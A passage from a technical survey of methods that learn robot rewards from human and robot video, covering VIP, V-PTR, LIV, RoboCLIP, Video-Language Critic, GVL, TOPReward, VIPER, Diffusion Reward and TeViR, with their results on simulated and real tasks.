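VIP's encoder is a ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers, which turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,024 numbers. Its training data is the subset of Ego4D that Nair and colleagues had prepared for R3M, about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames, or 4.3 million frames in total. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 32 clips and cut a random stretch out of each.
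2. Take four frames from each stretch: the first, the last (which serves as the goal), and two neighbors from in between.
3. Add three pairs of neighboring frames from other videos to the exponential term, so that unrelated scenes also move away from the goal.
4. Compute the distances to the goal frame, then the loss, and adjust the network.

Ma and colleagues also copied R3M's network, batch size and learning rate, so a comparison of the two models mostly measures the difference in objective. However, R3M also learned from written descriptions of the clips, which VIP did not use.

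### Results in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues ran their main tests in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a seven-jointed Franka arm has to move household objects into given positions. They used 12 tasks, each seen from 3 cameras, and specified each task with a goal image, the last frame of a successful demonstration from the same camera. In the easy setting, the arm started near the object and had 50 steps. In the hard setting, it started above the edge of the stove for every task and had 100 steps.

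They froze the encoder and compared it with four other ResNet50 encoders: R3M, two networks trained on ImageNet photographs (one with labels, one without), and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. The reward for each encoder was the decrease in distance to the goal image, measured in that encoder's own embedding space.

The first experiment tested planning. At each step, the planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, ran them in the simulator, and scored each by how close its last frame came to the goal. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks and was the only encoder to make real progress in the hard setting. With a larger planning budget, its success rate rose to 44%, while the other encoders often did worse than before.

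In the second experiment, which used online reinforcement learning, the embedding supplied both the policy's view of the scene and its reward. VIP's overall success rate was 40%, again well ahead of the rest. To test how much the reward contributed, Ma and colleagues kept VIP's embedding as the policy's input but replaced its reward with a sparse one that signaled actual task success. That policy solved no task. A policy given the simulator's exact state and the same sparse reward also made no progress.

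The sparse-reward result is consistent with the low odds of succeeding by chance, but it also depends on the training budget. Policies trained for 500,000 steps in the easy setting and a million in the hard one, while the HOLD experiments trained with a sparse reward for more than twice as long. Longer training might have helped some of the sparse-reward policies in FrankaKitchen succeed, but it would be impractical on a physical robot.

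Training on Ego4D does not by itself explain VIP's advantage, because other training methods applied to the same clips produced poor rewards. Better visual features do not seem to explain it either. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders only as input to policies that imitate demonstrations, success averaged 53.6% with VIP and 55.9% with R3M, against 41.8% to 45.0% with the three encoders trained on other data. R3M was slightly better than VIP for imitation but much worse as a reward, so how well an encoder supports imitation is a poor guide to whether distances in its embedding track progress.

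These results come from a simulator, under conditions that were favorable in some respects. The planner could try each action sequence in the same simulator it was acting in, so its predictions were never wrong, yet it still failed at about 70% of the tasks. The goal images also matched the camera and the scene. Ma and colleagues note that a single image can't express a task that depends on the order of its steps. They then used VIP's reward with a real arm and as few as 20 recordings per task.

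### A retest of the distances

Milikic and colleagues tested VIP's distances directly on another problem, in which a mobile robot must find the place shown in a photograph. They measured *Kendall's τ*, which compares the order of the predicted distances with the true order of the frames and runs from −1 (fully reversed) through 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). In simulated homes, the released VIP model scored 0.29 on stretches of up to 20 steps and 0.17 on stretches of up to 100. Retraining it on navigation data raised the scores to 0.55 and 0.38. The released model's low scores are not very surprising, since it had learned from people handling objects and the test was about moving through rooms.

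The more informative comparison changed only the loss and kept the network and navigation data the same. The data combined simulated walks through homes, walking videos filmed by people, and recordings from real robots.

| Loss | τ, up to 20 steps | τ, up to 50 steps | τ, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Squared error on the number of steps | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
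| Squared error's replacement in *VLD*, which allows for unreliable pairs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Quasimetric loss | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

VIP's loss ordered frames as well as plain regression did near the goal, but less well farther away. A distance that levels off near a maximum would produce this pattern, though Milikic and colleagues did not test that explanation. They note instead that VIP was previously tested on manipulation, where successive frames overlap heavily, whereas a robot two rooms from its goal may see nothing that appears in the goal image.

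Another known weakness of VIP, covered in the last row of the table, is that its distance is symmetric. Ma and colleagues acknowledged this but reported no practical harm. They suggested using a *quasimetric*, a distance that can differ by direction but still obeys the triangle inequality. When Milikic and colleagues tested a quasimetric loss, it was unstable and underestimated long distances. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) also defines value as the negative embedding distance, with a reward of −1 per step, and includes a quasimetric variant.

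Milikic and colleagues also trained a version of their own model without the simulated walks, using only walking videos and robot recordings. It gave nearly the same answer for every image, with a τ of 0.10 or less on the simulated homes in HM3D. They attribute this to the videos, in which people often walk without heading for any particular place. Clips of hands doing chores are probably more purposeful than walking tours, but the result shows how much a method of this kind depends on the assumption that people in videos are heading for the last frame.

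### Using the value function as a starting point

A learned value function can also help a robot without serving as its reward. *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (Bhateja, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces V-PTR, which learns a value function from Ego4D and then uses the network's weights to initialize the robot's own value function.

V-PTR uses the *intention-conditioned value function*, which Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine introduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023). The function takes a current image s, an outcome g and, as an extra input, an intention z. It estimates how soon and how often g would appear if someone in s acted in the best way to reach z. Suppose s shows a person holding a bowl of soup and z shows the soup heating in the microwave. An image g of the open microwave door should get a high value,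 even though opening the door is not the person's goal. This lets the network learn about many outcomes from one video.

The training method is *temporal-difference learning*. The network's estimate for the current frame moves toward a target built from its estimate for the next frame,

target = 1 (if s is the outcome g, otherwise 0) + γ · V(next frame, g, z),

where a delayed copy of the network supplies V on the right, to keep the target steady. The squared difference then gets a weight. If the step from s to the next frame brought the scene closer to z, judged by the network's own estimates, the weight is α, and otherwise it is 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a helpful step counts nine times as much as an unhelpful one. The network therefore learns mainly from the moments when people behaved as if they were pursuing z, which takes the place of choosing the best action.

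Learning without actions can also bias the value estimates. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), a closely related action-free method overestimates values when outcomes depend partly on chance, because it gives extra weight to lucky transitions without averaging over the unlucky ones. The method still performs well in practice.

After training on Ego4D, V-PTR trains on robot data in two stages. The first uses 150,000 recorded steps from the Bridge dataset of a WidowX arm doing various tasks in toy kitchens, and the second uses a small set of demonstrations of the target task. Both stages use conservative Q-learning, an offline method that holds down the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The reward comes from the robot recordings, with a 1 on each of the last three steps of a demonstration. If the value function learned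 from Ego4D is wrong about some scene, the robot data can correct it, and the error does not affect the reward. Unlike VIP's reward model, V-PTR needs robot recordings with actions and rewards.

Bhateja and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen that was not in the training data. Four tasks involved picking up and placing an object, with and without unfamiliar distracting objects nearby, and two were more complex.

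| Method | Pick and place | With distractors | Open microwave | Sweep beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-PTR (Ego4D, then robot data) | 24 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same robot training, no human video | 5 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| V-PTR without the Bridge data | 7 of 48 | 6 of 48 | not tested | not tested |
| VIP's encoder as the starting point | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
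| VIP's reward, weighting the imitation of demonstrations | not tested | not tested | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Human video and varied robot data each achieved little alone, but the combination did far better than either. The gap on the pick-and-place tasks is too large to be luck. The results based on 12 trials are less reliable. In a separate test with only 10 demonstrations per task, V-PTR opened the microwave 8 times out of 12, more than in the main test. It swept the beans twice, while the version without human video swept them 5 times.

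Some of V-PTR's advantage over VIP may also come from its architecture rather than its objective. VIP's network uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch. Bhateja and colleagues report that networks with batch normalization don't fine-tune stably with their offline method, so they froze the statistics for VIP. V-PTR's network used a different kind of normalization from the start.

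Two of the same researchers later turned this kind of value function back into a reward. In *ViVa*, Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025) trained it on Ego4D, fine-tuned it on recordings from the simulated robot's own environment, and added its output to a sparse reward. The robot therefore received a penalty at every step in proportion to its estimated distance from the goal. They also tried potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in that distance, but the returns varied more. Alakuijala and colleagues had earlier found, too, that the change in distance was a worse reward than the distance itself.

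In ViVa, pretraining on Ego4D helped most when there was little robot data, but without fine-tuning on the robot's environment, the reward did not let the policy learn the tasks. VIP's frozen reward reached 40% in FrankaKitchen without such fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in loss, image size, learning algorithm and tasks, so they don't show which of these caused the different results.

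## How can a sentence take the place of a goal image?

VIP and HOLD both need a picture of the finished task. In VIP's simulated kitchen, that picture was the last frame of a successful demonstration, so the tests depended on someone having already solved the task. For a real robot learning to open a microwave, a person would have to open the door, photograph it from the robot's camera, shut it again, and repeat this whenever the camera or the kitchen changed. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Video-Language Critic* that goal images typically have to specify irrelevant details such as the background. If a mug was on the counter in the picture and someone has since moved it, the embedding distance to the picture may never reach zero, even when the door is fully open.

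The instruction "open the microwave" works in any kitchen. A sentence can also pick out an object by its color or put several steps in order. But "open the microwave" doesn't specify how wide the door should swing or whether the arm may pull it by the corner. Zhang and colleagues note that language can leave out the physical details of progress, especially in long tasks with several parts. A reward model also has to learn which images match which words, and it can't learn this from the order of video frames alone.

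### Extending VIP to sentences

Ma and colleagues developed LIV (language-image value learning) by extending VIP's objective to accept a sentence as the goal, as well as an image. They trained it on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of human video with about 20,000 different written descriptions of its clips, such as "open microwave". The network started from CLIP's weights, so it could already match words with pictures.

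VIP's loss only needs an embedding to measure distances to, so the goal doesn't have to be an image. LIV adds a network ψ that turns a sentence l into an embedding with the same number of dimensions as the image embedding, and uses ψ(l) where VIP uses φ(g). This gives one loss for image goals and another for sentences, but neither explicitly pulls the two kinds of goal together, so the embedding of the sentence "open microwave" could end up far from that of a picture of an open microwave.

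Ma and colleagues found the connection in a special case. Suppose a video consists of its last frame repeated, so the first, current and next frames are all the same picture. All three distances in VIP's loss are then equal, and with a sentence as the goal the loss simplifies to

−log [ e^(−(1 − γ) · d(g, l)) / E[e^(−(1 − γ) · d(g′, l))] ] + 1.

Here g is the final frame of the clip that the sentence describes, and g′ ranges over the final frames of all the clips. Apart from the constant, this is InfoNCE with the sentence as the anchor, its matching final frame as the positive and the other final frames as negatives. CLIP's training used the same kind of loss.

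Any captioned clip can supply such a video, so the final version of LIV adds VIP's loss with image goals to an InfoNCE loss between final frames and sentences, weighting the two equally. VIP's loss arranges the frames by their distance from the final frame, and InfoNCE puts the sentence near that frame, so distance to the sentence should also shrink over the clip. When training on EPIC-KITCHENS, Ma and colleagues also kept the VIP loss with sentence goals because it produced better models in early tests.

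The score is a scaled cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

S(o; l) = cos(φ(o), ψ(l)) / (1 − γ).

LIV multiplies the cosine by 50 because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, whereas VIP's values go down to −50 at γ = 0.98. As in VIP, the reward for a step is the change in this scaled score. If a movement raises the cosine between the camera image and "open microwave" from 0.20 to 0.22, the reward is 1.

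On some robot videos, the LIV model trained only on human footage tracked progress well. When a robot put a hat on a bottle, the distance to the goal rose briefly in the middle, where the robot lifted the hat higher than it needed to. In longer clips where a robot did something and then undid it, such as opening and closing a fridge, the distances to the sentence and to the final frame moved in opposite directions, as they should. The sentence curves were rougher than the image curves, though, and in several other clips the distance to the sentence didn't follow progress at all.

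### How well LIV's reward supports planning

Ma and colleagues then used the reward for planning in two simulators. FrankaKitchen had five tasks, and a fixed motion helped the planner by bringing the gripper close to the right object. Meta-World had six instructions for a tabletop scene with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. The fine-tuned models in the table were also trained on data recorded in the simulators, with 50 demonstrations per kitchen task and 50,000 episodes of random movement in Meta-World with automatically written captions.

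| Reward model | FrankaKitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, no robot data | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with its own loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| CLIP, no robot data | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| R3M's language score, no robot data | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| LOReL, trained only on the simulator's data | 9.6% | 47.9% |

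LOReL is an earlier classifier that estimates whether the change from the first frame to the current one fulfils an instruction. It beat the human-video version of LIV in both simulators. Most of LIV's final performance came from the robot data. Training LIV on kitchen videos contributed about 5 points in FrankaKitchen and 10 in Meta-World, judging by the gap between fine-tuned LIV and CLIP fine-tuned with the same loss. The 5-point gain is about as large as the uncertainty that Ma and colleagues report for each figure.

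R3M's 8.8% result in the kitchen without any robot data is misleading, because R3M reached 12.1% when Ma and colleagues replaced the instructions with random ones. Training had made its language score rise for frames farther apart in time, which usually look more different, so it rewarded almost any visible change. Fine-tuned LIV dropped from 20% to 0% with random instructions, so its language score did depend on the instruction.

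Fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss made it a better reward but a worse visual encoder. In the kitchen, policies that used it to imitate demonstrations succeeded 14% of the time, down from 22% before fine-tuning. The planners judged each plan by its last frame, the only one that CLIP's loss matches to the sentence, but an imitating policy needs usable embeddings for every frame. Ma and colleagues also ran LIV on a real arm, but as the policy's encoder for images and instructions, not as its reward.

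### One score for a whole episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, took a video network off the shelf and used it without any fine-tuning. The network, S3D, had learned from HowTo100M, a large collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. The clips include no robot manipulation. S3D gives a video and a sentence embeddings that can be compared directly, so the reward is a scalar product:

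reward at the last step = z(goal) · z(episode), and 0 at every earlier step.

The goal can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. Unlike a sparse reward for success, this reward distinguishes between failures. If two failed attempts at the microwave score 0.30 and 0.45, training reinforces the second more. But it reinforces every movement in that attempt equally, including any wasted ones, because the reward doesn't show which step helped.

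RoboCLIP's policies all learned in simulation. On three Meta-World tasks specified by a sentence, they earned more than twice the true task reward of two imitation methods that learn a reward from a demonstration. Those methods received one demonstration and the simulator's exact state, while RoboCLIP's reward used only the video, though its policy also received the state. The sentences described what the camera showed, so the one for closing a door was "robot closing black box".

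In FrankaKitchen, where sentences matched the simulated scenes poorly, Sontakke and colleagues based the reward on a single video of the robot doing each task. The policies learned all three tasks and also copied the demonstrator's style. In one case the arm imitated a twirl of the wrist, missed the cabinet's handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The researchers also used a phone video of a person opening a fridge as the goal for a simulated arm opening a door.

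An image-only alternative, which used CLIP to compare the sentence with the last frame of the episode, gave almost no useful signal. Sontakke and colleagues attribute this to the lack of motion information, though CLIP had also been trained on different data. A practical weakness of their results is that they trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the policy with the best true task reward, which a real robot could not measure.

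### Adding order to the match

Alakuijala, who also led the work on HOLD, and her colleagues combined caption matching with frame order in Video-Language Critic. It passes 12 frames and a caption through CLIP's encoders. A further network then reads them together and gives a score after each frame, based on everything up to that point. The loss has two parts. One is contrastive, as in CLIP: each video should match its own caption better than the other captions, and each caption should match its own video. The other penalizes any drop in the score over a successful video:

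α · Σ max(0, S(frames 1 to t) − S(frames 1 to t + 1)), with α = 33.

Suppose the scores after four successive frames are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Only the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 counts, so the penalty is 33 × 0.1 = 3.3. A score that never changes has no penalty, so this term alone can't make the score rise.

A network can match many captions in the contrastive part just by spotting the objects they mention, so a closed microwave fits "open the microwave" quite well. Alakuijala and colleagues therefore added videos of failed attempts as negatives. They also built 19 test cases in which the robot reaches for different objects in the same starting scene and only one choice is right. The model picked the right video 80% of the time without the ranking term and 88% with it.

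Video-Language Critic leaves learning from human video to future work. One version of its critic was trained on 2,000 successful and 1,600 failed episodes from Meta-World, and another on about 698,000 captioned episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real-robot recordings from many laboratories. In both cases, a simulated arm learned from the critic's reward plus a sparse reward for success. Across 25 Meta-World tasks, average success was 58% with the sparse reward alone, 63% with the Open X-Embodiment version and 78% with the Meta-World version. Success on each task was measured after as much training as the arm needed to solve it with a hand-written reward.

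On six tasks missing from its Meta-World training data, the critic reached 72%, against 41% for the sparse reward, 50% for RoboCLIP and 59% for LOReL. The reported average for LIV is 39%, but its two component figures (30% on two tasks and 63% on four) give an average of 52% across the six tasks. The learned models were all fine-tuned on the same Meta-World videos, so the comparison provides little evidence about human video.

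### Asking for percentages

LIV and Video-Language Critic each had to be trained for this purpose. By 2024, general *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text, could describe a video. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which asks a VLM how far along the task is. Ma also led the work on VIP and LIV.

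When a VLM receives the frames in order and estimates a completion percentage for each, its answers rise steadily whether or not the robot is making progress. Ma and colleagues suspect this comes from training on ordered video. Asking about one frame at a time doesn't work either, because the answers are inconsistent with each other. GVL instead gives the VLM 30 frames together in random order, so a frame's position in the prompt doesn't reveal when it occurred. The starting frame comes first, labeled 0%, because without it the same frames could show a door being opened or closed.

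For the microwave clip, the prompt shows frame 1 as the start and then, for example, frames 90, 30 and 60. The VLM describes each frame and outputs completion estimates of 100%, 25% and 60%. In the original order these are 25, 60 and 100, so the rewards for the three stretches are 25, 35 and 40 points. If the hand had slipped off the handle by frame 60 and the door was still shut, a good estimate for that frame would be about 10%, making the reward for that stretch −15. If the prompt showed the frames in order, the model would tend to output something like 33, 67 and 100 whether or not the hand had slipped.

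Two tests support shuffling the frames. On a mixture of successful and failed attempts in simulation, GVL's scores followed the order of the frames much better for the successes. Without shuffling, successes and failures looked largely the same. Ma and colleagues also paired videos of 13 tasks with all 13 descriptions. With shuffling, the scores followed the frame order best under the correct description for 9 of the 13 tasks, and the VLM often returned a refusal instead of scores for a mismatched pair. Without shuffling, the ordering looked good whatever the description.

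Human video can still help as an example in the prompt. Ma and colleagues filmed people doing the same tasks as a two-armed robot and put the shuffled frames of one such video, with their percentages, before the robot's frames. This improved the predictions for the robot. They also used GVL's scores, with one example in the prompt, to weight demonstrations in imitation learning on the real robot. In 10 trials per task, success rose on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two, where the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress.

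### Reading the probability of one word

GVL needs a model that can write 30 sensible numbers in the right format, and it does much worse with openly available VLMs than with the best proprietary ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at expressing progress as numbers. Before writing each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible choice. TOPReward uses one of those probabilities directly.

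The VLM sees the video up to the current moment, in its normal order, followed by the statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and has to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that its next token is "True":

S(t) = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

Suppose this probability is 2% when the arm reaches for the microwave, 10% when the gripper is on the handle and 60% when the door is open. The scores are the natural logarithms of these probabilities: −3.91, −2.30 and −0.51. The score rises by 1.61 in the first step and 1.79 in the second, so getting from 2% to 10% counts for nearly as much as getting from 10% to 60%. When training a robot to imitate demonstrations, Chen and colleagues weight each step by e raised to 0.2 times the increase, and cap the weight at 2. The two steps here get weights of 1.38 and 1.43.

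For plots and evaluation, they rescale each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which turns the three scores into 0, 0.47 and 1. The rescaled scores are unsuitable as a reward during an attempt, because the highest score is known only at the end. Rescaling also gives every video a score of 1 somewhere, even if the robot never opened the door.

The score depends strongly on the instruction. For 150 successful robot videos, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, or probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The score ranks the instructions correctly, but 19% is low for a task the robot has just completed, so it should not be read as the chance of success. Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, but that worked less well, probably because seeing an apple makes the word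 "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

TOPReward requires no training, but its scores depend on the choice of word and prompt format. Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed robot episodes. When they put the same prompt in the models' chat format, the agreement between the scores and the order of the frames fell by about half for one model and about a fifth for another.

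### What changed with general models

General VLMs made the sentence much more useful as a goal. The user can name a new object or task without collecting footage or training a network, and the score can reflect the whole video. By contrast, LIV without robot data could barely plan from sentences in the simulated kitchen, and the Meta-World version of Video-Language Critic needed thousands of simulated episodes. Later models that researchers fine-tune on large robot collections start from general VLMs.

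However, the success of GVL and TOPReward is weak evidence for learning rewards from human video, because a general VLM learns from a much broader mixture of material and neither paper tests which part of it lets the model judge progress. VIP and LIV are trained with objectives that define the score as a discounted number of steps to the goal, even if the trained networks only approximate it. GVL's percentages and TOPReward's log-probabilities have no such definition. Zhang and colleagues regard these scores as a prior about meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress, and note that they often need rescaling, thresholds or careful prompts.

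A model may interpret the sentence correctly and still score the wrong thing. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators built on pretrained models and found that their step-by-step scores tracked how far an execution had advanced more closely than whether the task's conditions were met.

General VLMs are also slower. LIV scores a camera image with one pass through a 50-layer network, which suits a planner that compares many action sequences. The planner in LIV's kitchen test considered 128 at a time. TOPReward would have to run a VLM once for each sequence, and the smaller VLMs tested have about 8 billion parameters.

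## Can a video generation model judge a robot's behavior?

GVL and TOPReward give a general model an instruction and read a score from its answer. A video generation model, by contrast, has learned how scenes tend to continue. VIPER, the earliest method in this section, rewards the robot when the model assigns a high probability to the robot's next camera image. Later methods generate a video of the whole task and reward the robot for resembling it, or retrain the generator to output a value instead of a video.

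### The probability of the next frame

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Video Prediction Rewards (VIPER). They trained a video model on recordings of an expert doing a task, froze it, and then trained a policy with the reward

r = ln p(next frame | last few frames).

If the training videos all show a microwave door swinging open after a gripper closes on the handle, the model gives a higher probability, and therefore a higher reward, to a frame in which the door has started to move than to one in which the gripper has drifted away. The reward requires no actions or goal image, because the choice of training videos defines the task. A model that covers several tasks is also given a label for the current one.

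Assigning a probability to an image takes two networks. One compresses each image of 64 by 64 pixels into a grid of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 codes, each from a list of 1,024. The other, a transformer like those in language models, predicts the codes one at a time from the preceding frames and the earlier codes in the same frame. The reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the codes in the new frame. If each of 64 codes has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 64 × ln 0.9 = −6.7. If eight of those codes, around the gripper, instead have a probability of 0.01 each because the gripper moved in a way the experts never did, the reward falls to −42.7.

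VIPER scores frames that the robot has already recorded, so it never has to generate video during policy training. DVD's planner, by contrast, needed a predicted video for every candidate movement.

### Why the likeliest video is the wrong target

A policy that maximizes this reward alone seeks the most probable video. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the problem using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. But there are about 10²⁹¹ sequences with 600 heads, so a person flipping the coin will see roughly 600 heads, not 1,000. Likewise, a robot that always makes the most predictable movement produces a video that no expert would.

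The remedy is to match the whole distribution of expert videos. Write q for the distribution of videos that the policy produces and p for the video model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[ln p] − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q, which grows as the policy's videos become more varied. Splitting both terms frame by frame shows that a policy minimizes the divergence by maximizing the sum over all steps of

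ln p(next frame | earlier frames) + H[q(next frame | earlier frames)].

The first term is VIPER's reward, and the second is the policy's entropy, which rewards variety. In the coin example, a policy that always produces heads gets ln 0.6 = −0.51 per flip from the first term, while one that produces heads 60% of the time averages −0.67. The entropy is 0 for constant heads and 0.67 for the 60% mixture. The totals are therefore −0.51 and 0, so the policy that matches the coin's behavior scores higher.

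The entropy of a policy's videos is hard to compute, so VIPER replaces it with a weighted exploration bonus. One version, *random network distillation* (RND), trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network and uses its error as the bonus, which is large for unfamiliar images. The other rewards disagreement among several models that predict the next step. Neither bonus equals the entropy in the formula, so the derivation motivates the reward but does not guarantee that the policy will match the experts. In practice, the policy's behavior collapsed without a bonus.

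### Results on 28 tasks

VIPER's training videos came from expert agents and motion planners in simulation, not from people, and the policies then trained in the same simulators. The expert agents had learned from the true task reward, and the motion planners had full knowledge of the scene.

| Simulated tasks | Source of the training videos | VIPER compared with agents trained on the true task reward |
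|---|---|---|
| 15 control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart | Best 50 of 1,000 episodes by an expert agent | Slightly worse |
| 7 Atari video games | Best 100 of 1,000 episodes by an expert agent | Nearly as good |
| 6 robot-arm tasks (RLBench) | 100 demonstrations per task by a motion planner | Better |

VIPER's policies learned these tasks without any task reward. On the control tasks, the comparison agents had the simulator's exact state and a dense reward, so coming close to them from images alone is a strong result. On the six robot-arm tasks, the only ones that involve manipulation, the comparison agents received only a very sparse reward after long sequences of actions, so VIPER's advantage there mostly reflects the value of a dense signal.

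Escontrela and colleagues also tested whether the reward carries over from one robot arm to another. They trained one model on 23 tasks with a Sawyer arm and 30 with a Franka arm, and 20 of the tasks were common to both. The model provided a useful reward for the Franka on a task that appeared in the training data only with the Sawyer. The embodiment gap here is smaller than between a human hand and a gripper, since both arms are industrial machines rendered in the same simulator.

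### Standing still, and the scoreboard in Pong

On the robot-arm tasks, the video model at first gave high likelihoods to videos in which nothing moved, and the policies it trained rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the frames were too close together in time. The arm in the demonstrations started slowly, so neighboring frames were nearly identical and predicting no change was usually accurate. They fixed this by keeping only every fourth frame, both in training the model and in computing the reward. A model that sees no earlier frames would have the same fault on many tasks, since one pose held forever can be as probable as any other. Agents trained with another video model, which predicts a single future instead of a distribution, also often ended up motionless.

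The score display in Pong caused another failure. The expert never conceded a point, so every training video showed the opponent's score as zero. When the learning agent conceded its first point, the display showed a number absent from the training videos, the reward became noisy, and the agent played more erratically. Covering the scoreboard during the model's training made the policies more stable.

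A programmer can spot a game's scoreboard in advance, but in a real kitchen the equivalent might be a clock on the wall, a change in daylight or somebody walking past. The sum over codes gives every patch of the image the same weight, so a change in lighting across half the picture can outweigh a latch that covers two patches. Compression can also remove the important object entirely, as when a small grid of codes did not represent the ball in the Atari game Breakout.

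### How much the predictions vary

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, using a network that has learned to undo noise added to real images. Runs that start from different noise can end in different images. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a higher reward when these images differ less. Its model generates the next video frame from the previous two. If those two frames resemble a moment in an expert's video, the training data shows what comes next, and repeated runs give nearly the same picture. If they show an arm waving at random, the training data gives little guidance, and the runs give different pictures.

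Huang and colleagues checked this argument on seven tasks from the Meta-World simulator by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. They measured the similarity between generated images with an index that equals 1 when two images are identical. The index averaged 0.94 for expert behavior, 0.90 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.83 when all of them were. The model had been trained on these tasks, and the difference between expert and random behavior was smaller on tasks it had not seen.

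Diffusion Reward uses the negative *conditional entropy* as its reward, which is the average of ln p(next frame | last two frames) over frames that the model itself generates. Suppose a gripper is on the microwave handle and the model gives three possible next frames probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The reward is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.39, whatever the robot does next. If the gripper slips and produces one of the improbable frames, VIPER's reward for that step is ln 0.05 = −3.0. Diffusion Reward's reward changes only at the next step, when the slip is part of the history. But it depends less on an exact match with the training videos. On expert videos outside the training set, VIPER's score dropped sharply although the behavior was just as good, while the entropy score stayed close to its usual level for experts.

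Policies trained with Diffusion Reward learned 10 simulated tasks. Their success rates were 38% higher than the best alternative's on seven gripper tasks and 35% higher on three dexterous-hand tasks. The reward also helped on tasks missing from its training videos. Those videos, 20 to 50 per task, came from scripted controllers and trained policies, so this reward was not learned from human video either.

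The entropy is only one part of the reward, which for nearly all tasks was

0.05 × (standardized entropy reward) + 0.95 × (RND bonus) + (sparse reward for success).

When Huang and colleagues removed the sparse reward, performance on the two hardest tasks fell sharply. They estimated the entropy from a single generated frame, which makes the reward noisy. A version without randomness did worse, and learning stalled partway when they used four frames per estimate. Some of the learned reward's benefit may therefore come from noise that keeps the policy exploring. On two door-opening tasks, the learned reward for expert videos fell during the final stage, as the door was opening, possibly because a door's motion is hard to model.

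### Generating a video for the robot to follow

VIPER and Diffusion Reward look one frame ahead, so they indicate whether the robot is acting like an expert at the moment but not how much of the task remains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TeViR*, addressed this by generating the whole task in advance. A text-to-video diffusion model receives the first camera image and an instruction, such as "Open a door", and produces a sequence of eight frames, numbered 0 to 7. At every step, the reward adds up

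- the similarity between the current image and the closest generated frame,
- 0.125 times the number of that frame,
- 1 if the image is similar enough to frame 7, and
- an RND bonus for exploration.

The search for the closest frame covers only the frames the robot has reached, and extends by one frame when the similarity passes a threshold. If the robot has reached frame 3 and its image matches that frame with a similarity of 0.85, it earns 0.85 + 0.375 = 1.225 plus the exploration bonus. An arm that jerks at the door without first gripping the handle gets no extra credit from the later frames. But the published formula does not apply this check to the last frame, so a scene that happens to look finished still earns the bonus of 1. The reward also depends on the current position rather than the change in position, so an arm can keep collecting reward by hovering near a late frame.

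The paper uses "pretrained" to mean only that its video model was trained before the policy. The model learned from 30 expert videos per task and camera view. A scripted controller produced the videos in simulation, and human operators steering the arm produced them for the real-robot tests.

Without any reward from the environment, TeViR learned eight Meta-World tasks on which VIPER, RoboCLIP and Diffusion Reward (run without its sparse reward) mostly failed. VIPER had worked without a task reward in its own tests, but those used different tasks and a different team's implementation. The two results therefore don't conflict, but they suggest that VIPER's success is hard to carry over to new settings.

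Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of damaging the generated videos. They compared TeViR with UniPi, an earlier method that generates a video and infers the actions between its frames, so the robot follows the video directly.

| Damage to the generated video | Pressing a handle, TeViR | Pressing a handle, UniPi | Closing a window, TeViR | Closing a window, UniPi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
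| 12.5% of frames wrong | 86.7% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| 25% of frames wrong | 26.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Moderate noise (20 dB) | 96.7% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Heavy noise (10 dB) | 6.7% | 0% | 56.7% | 0% |

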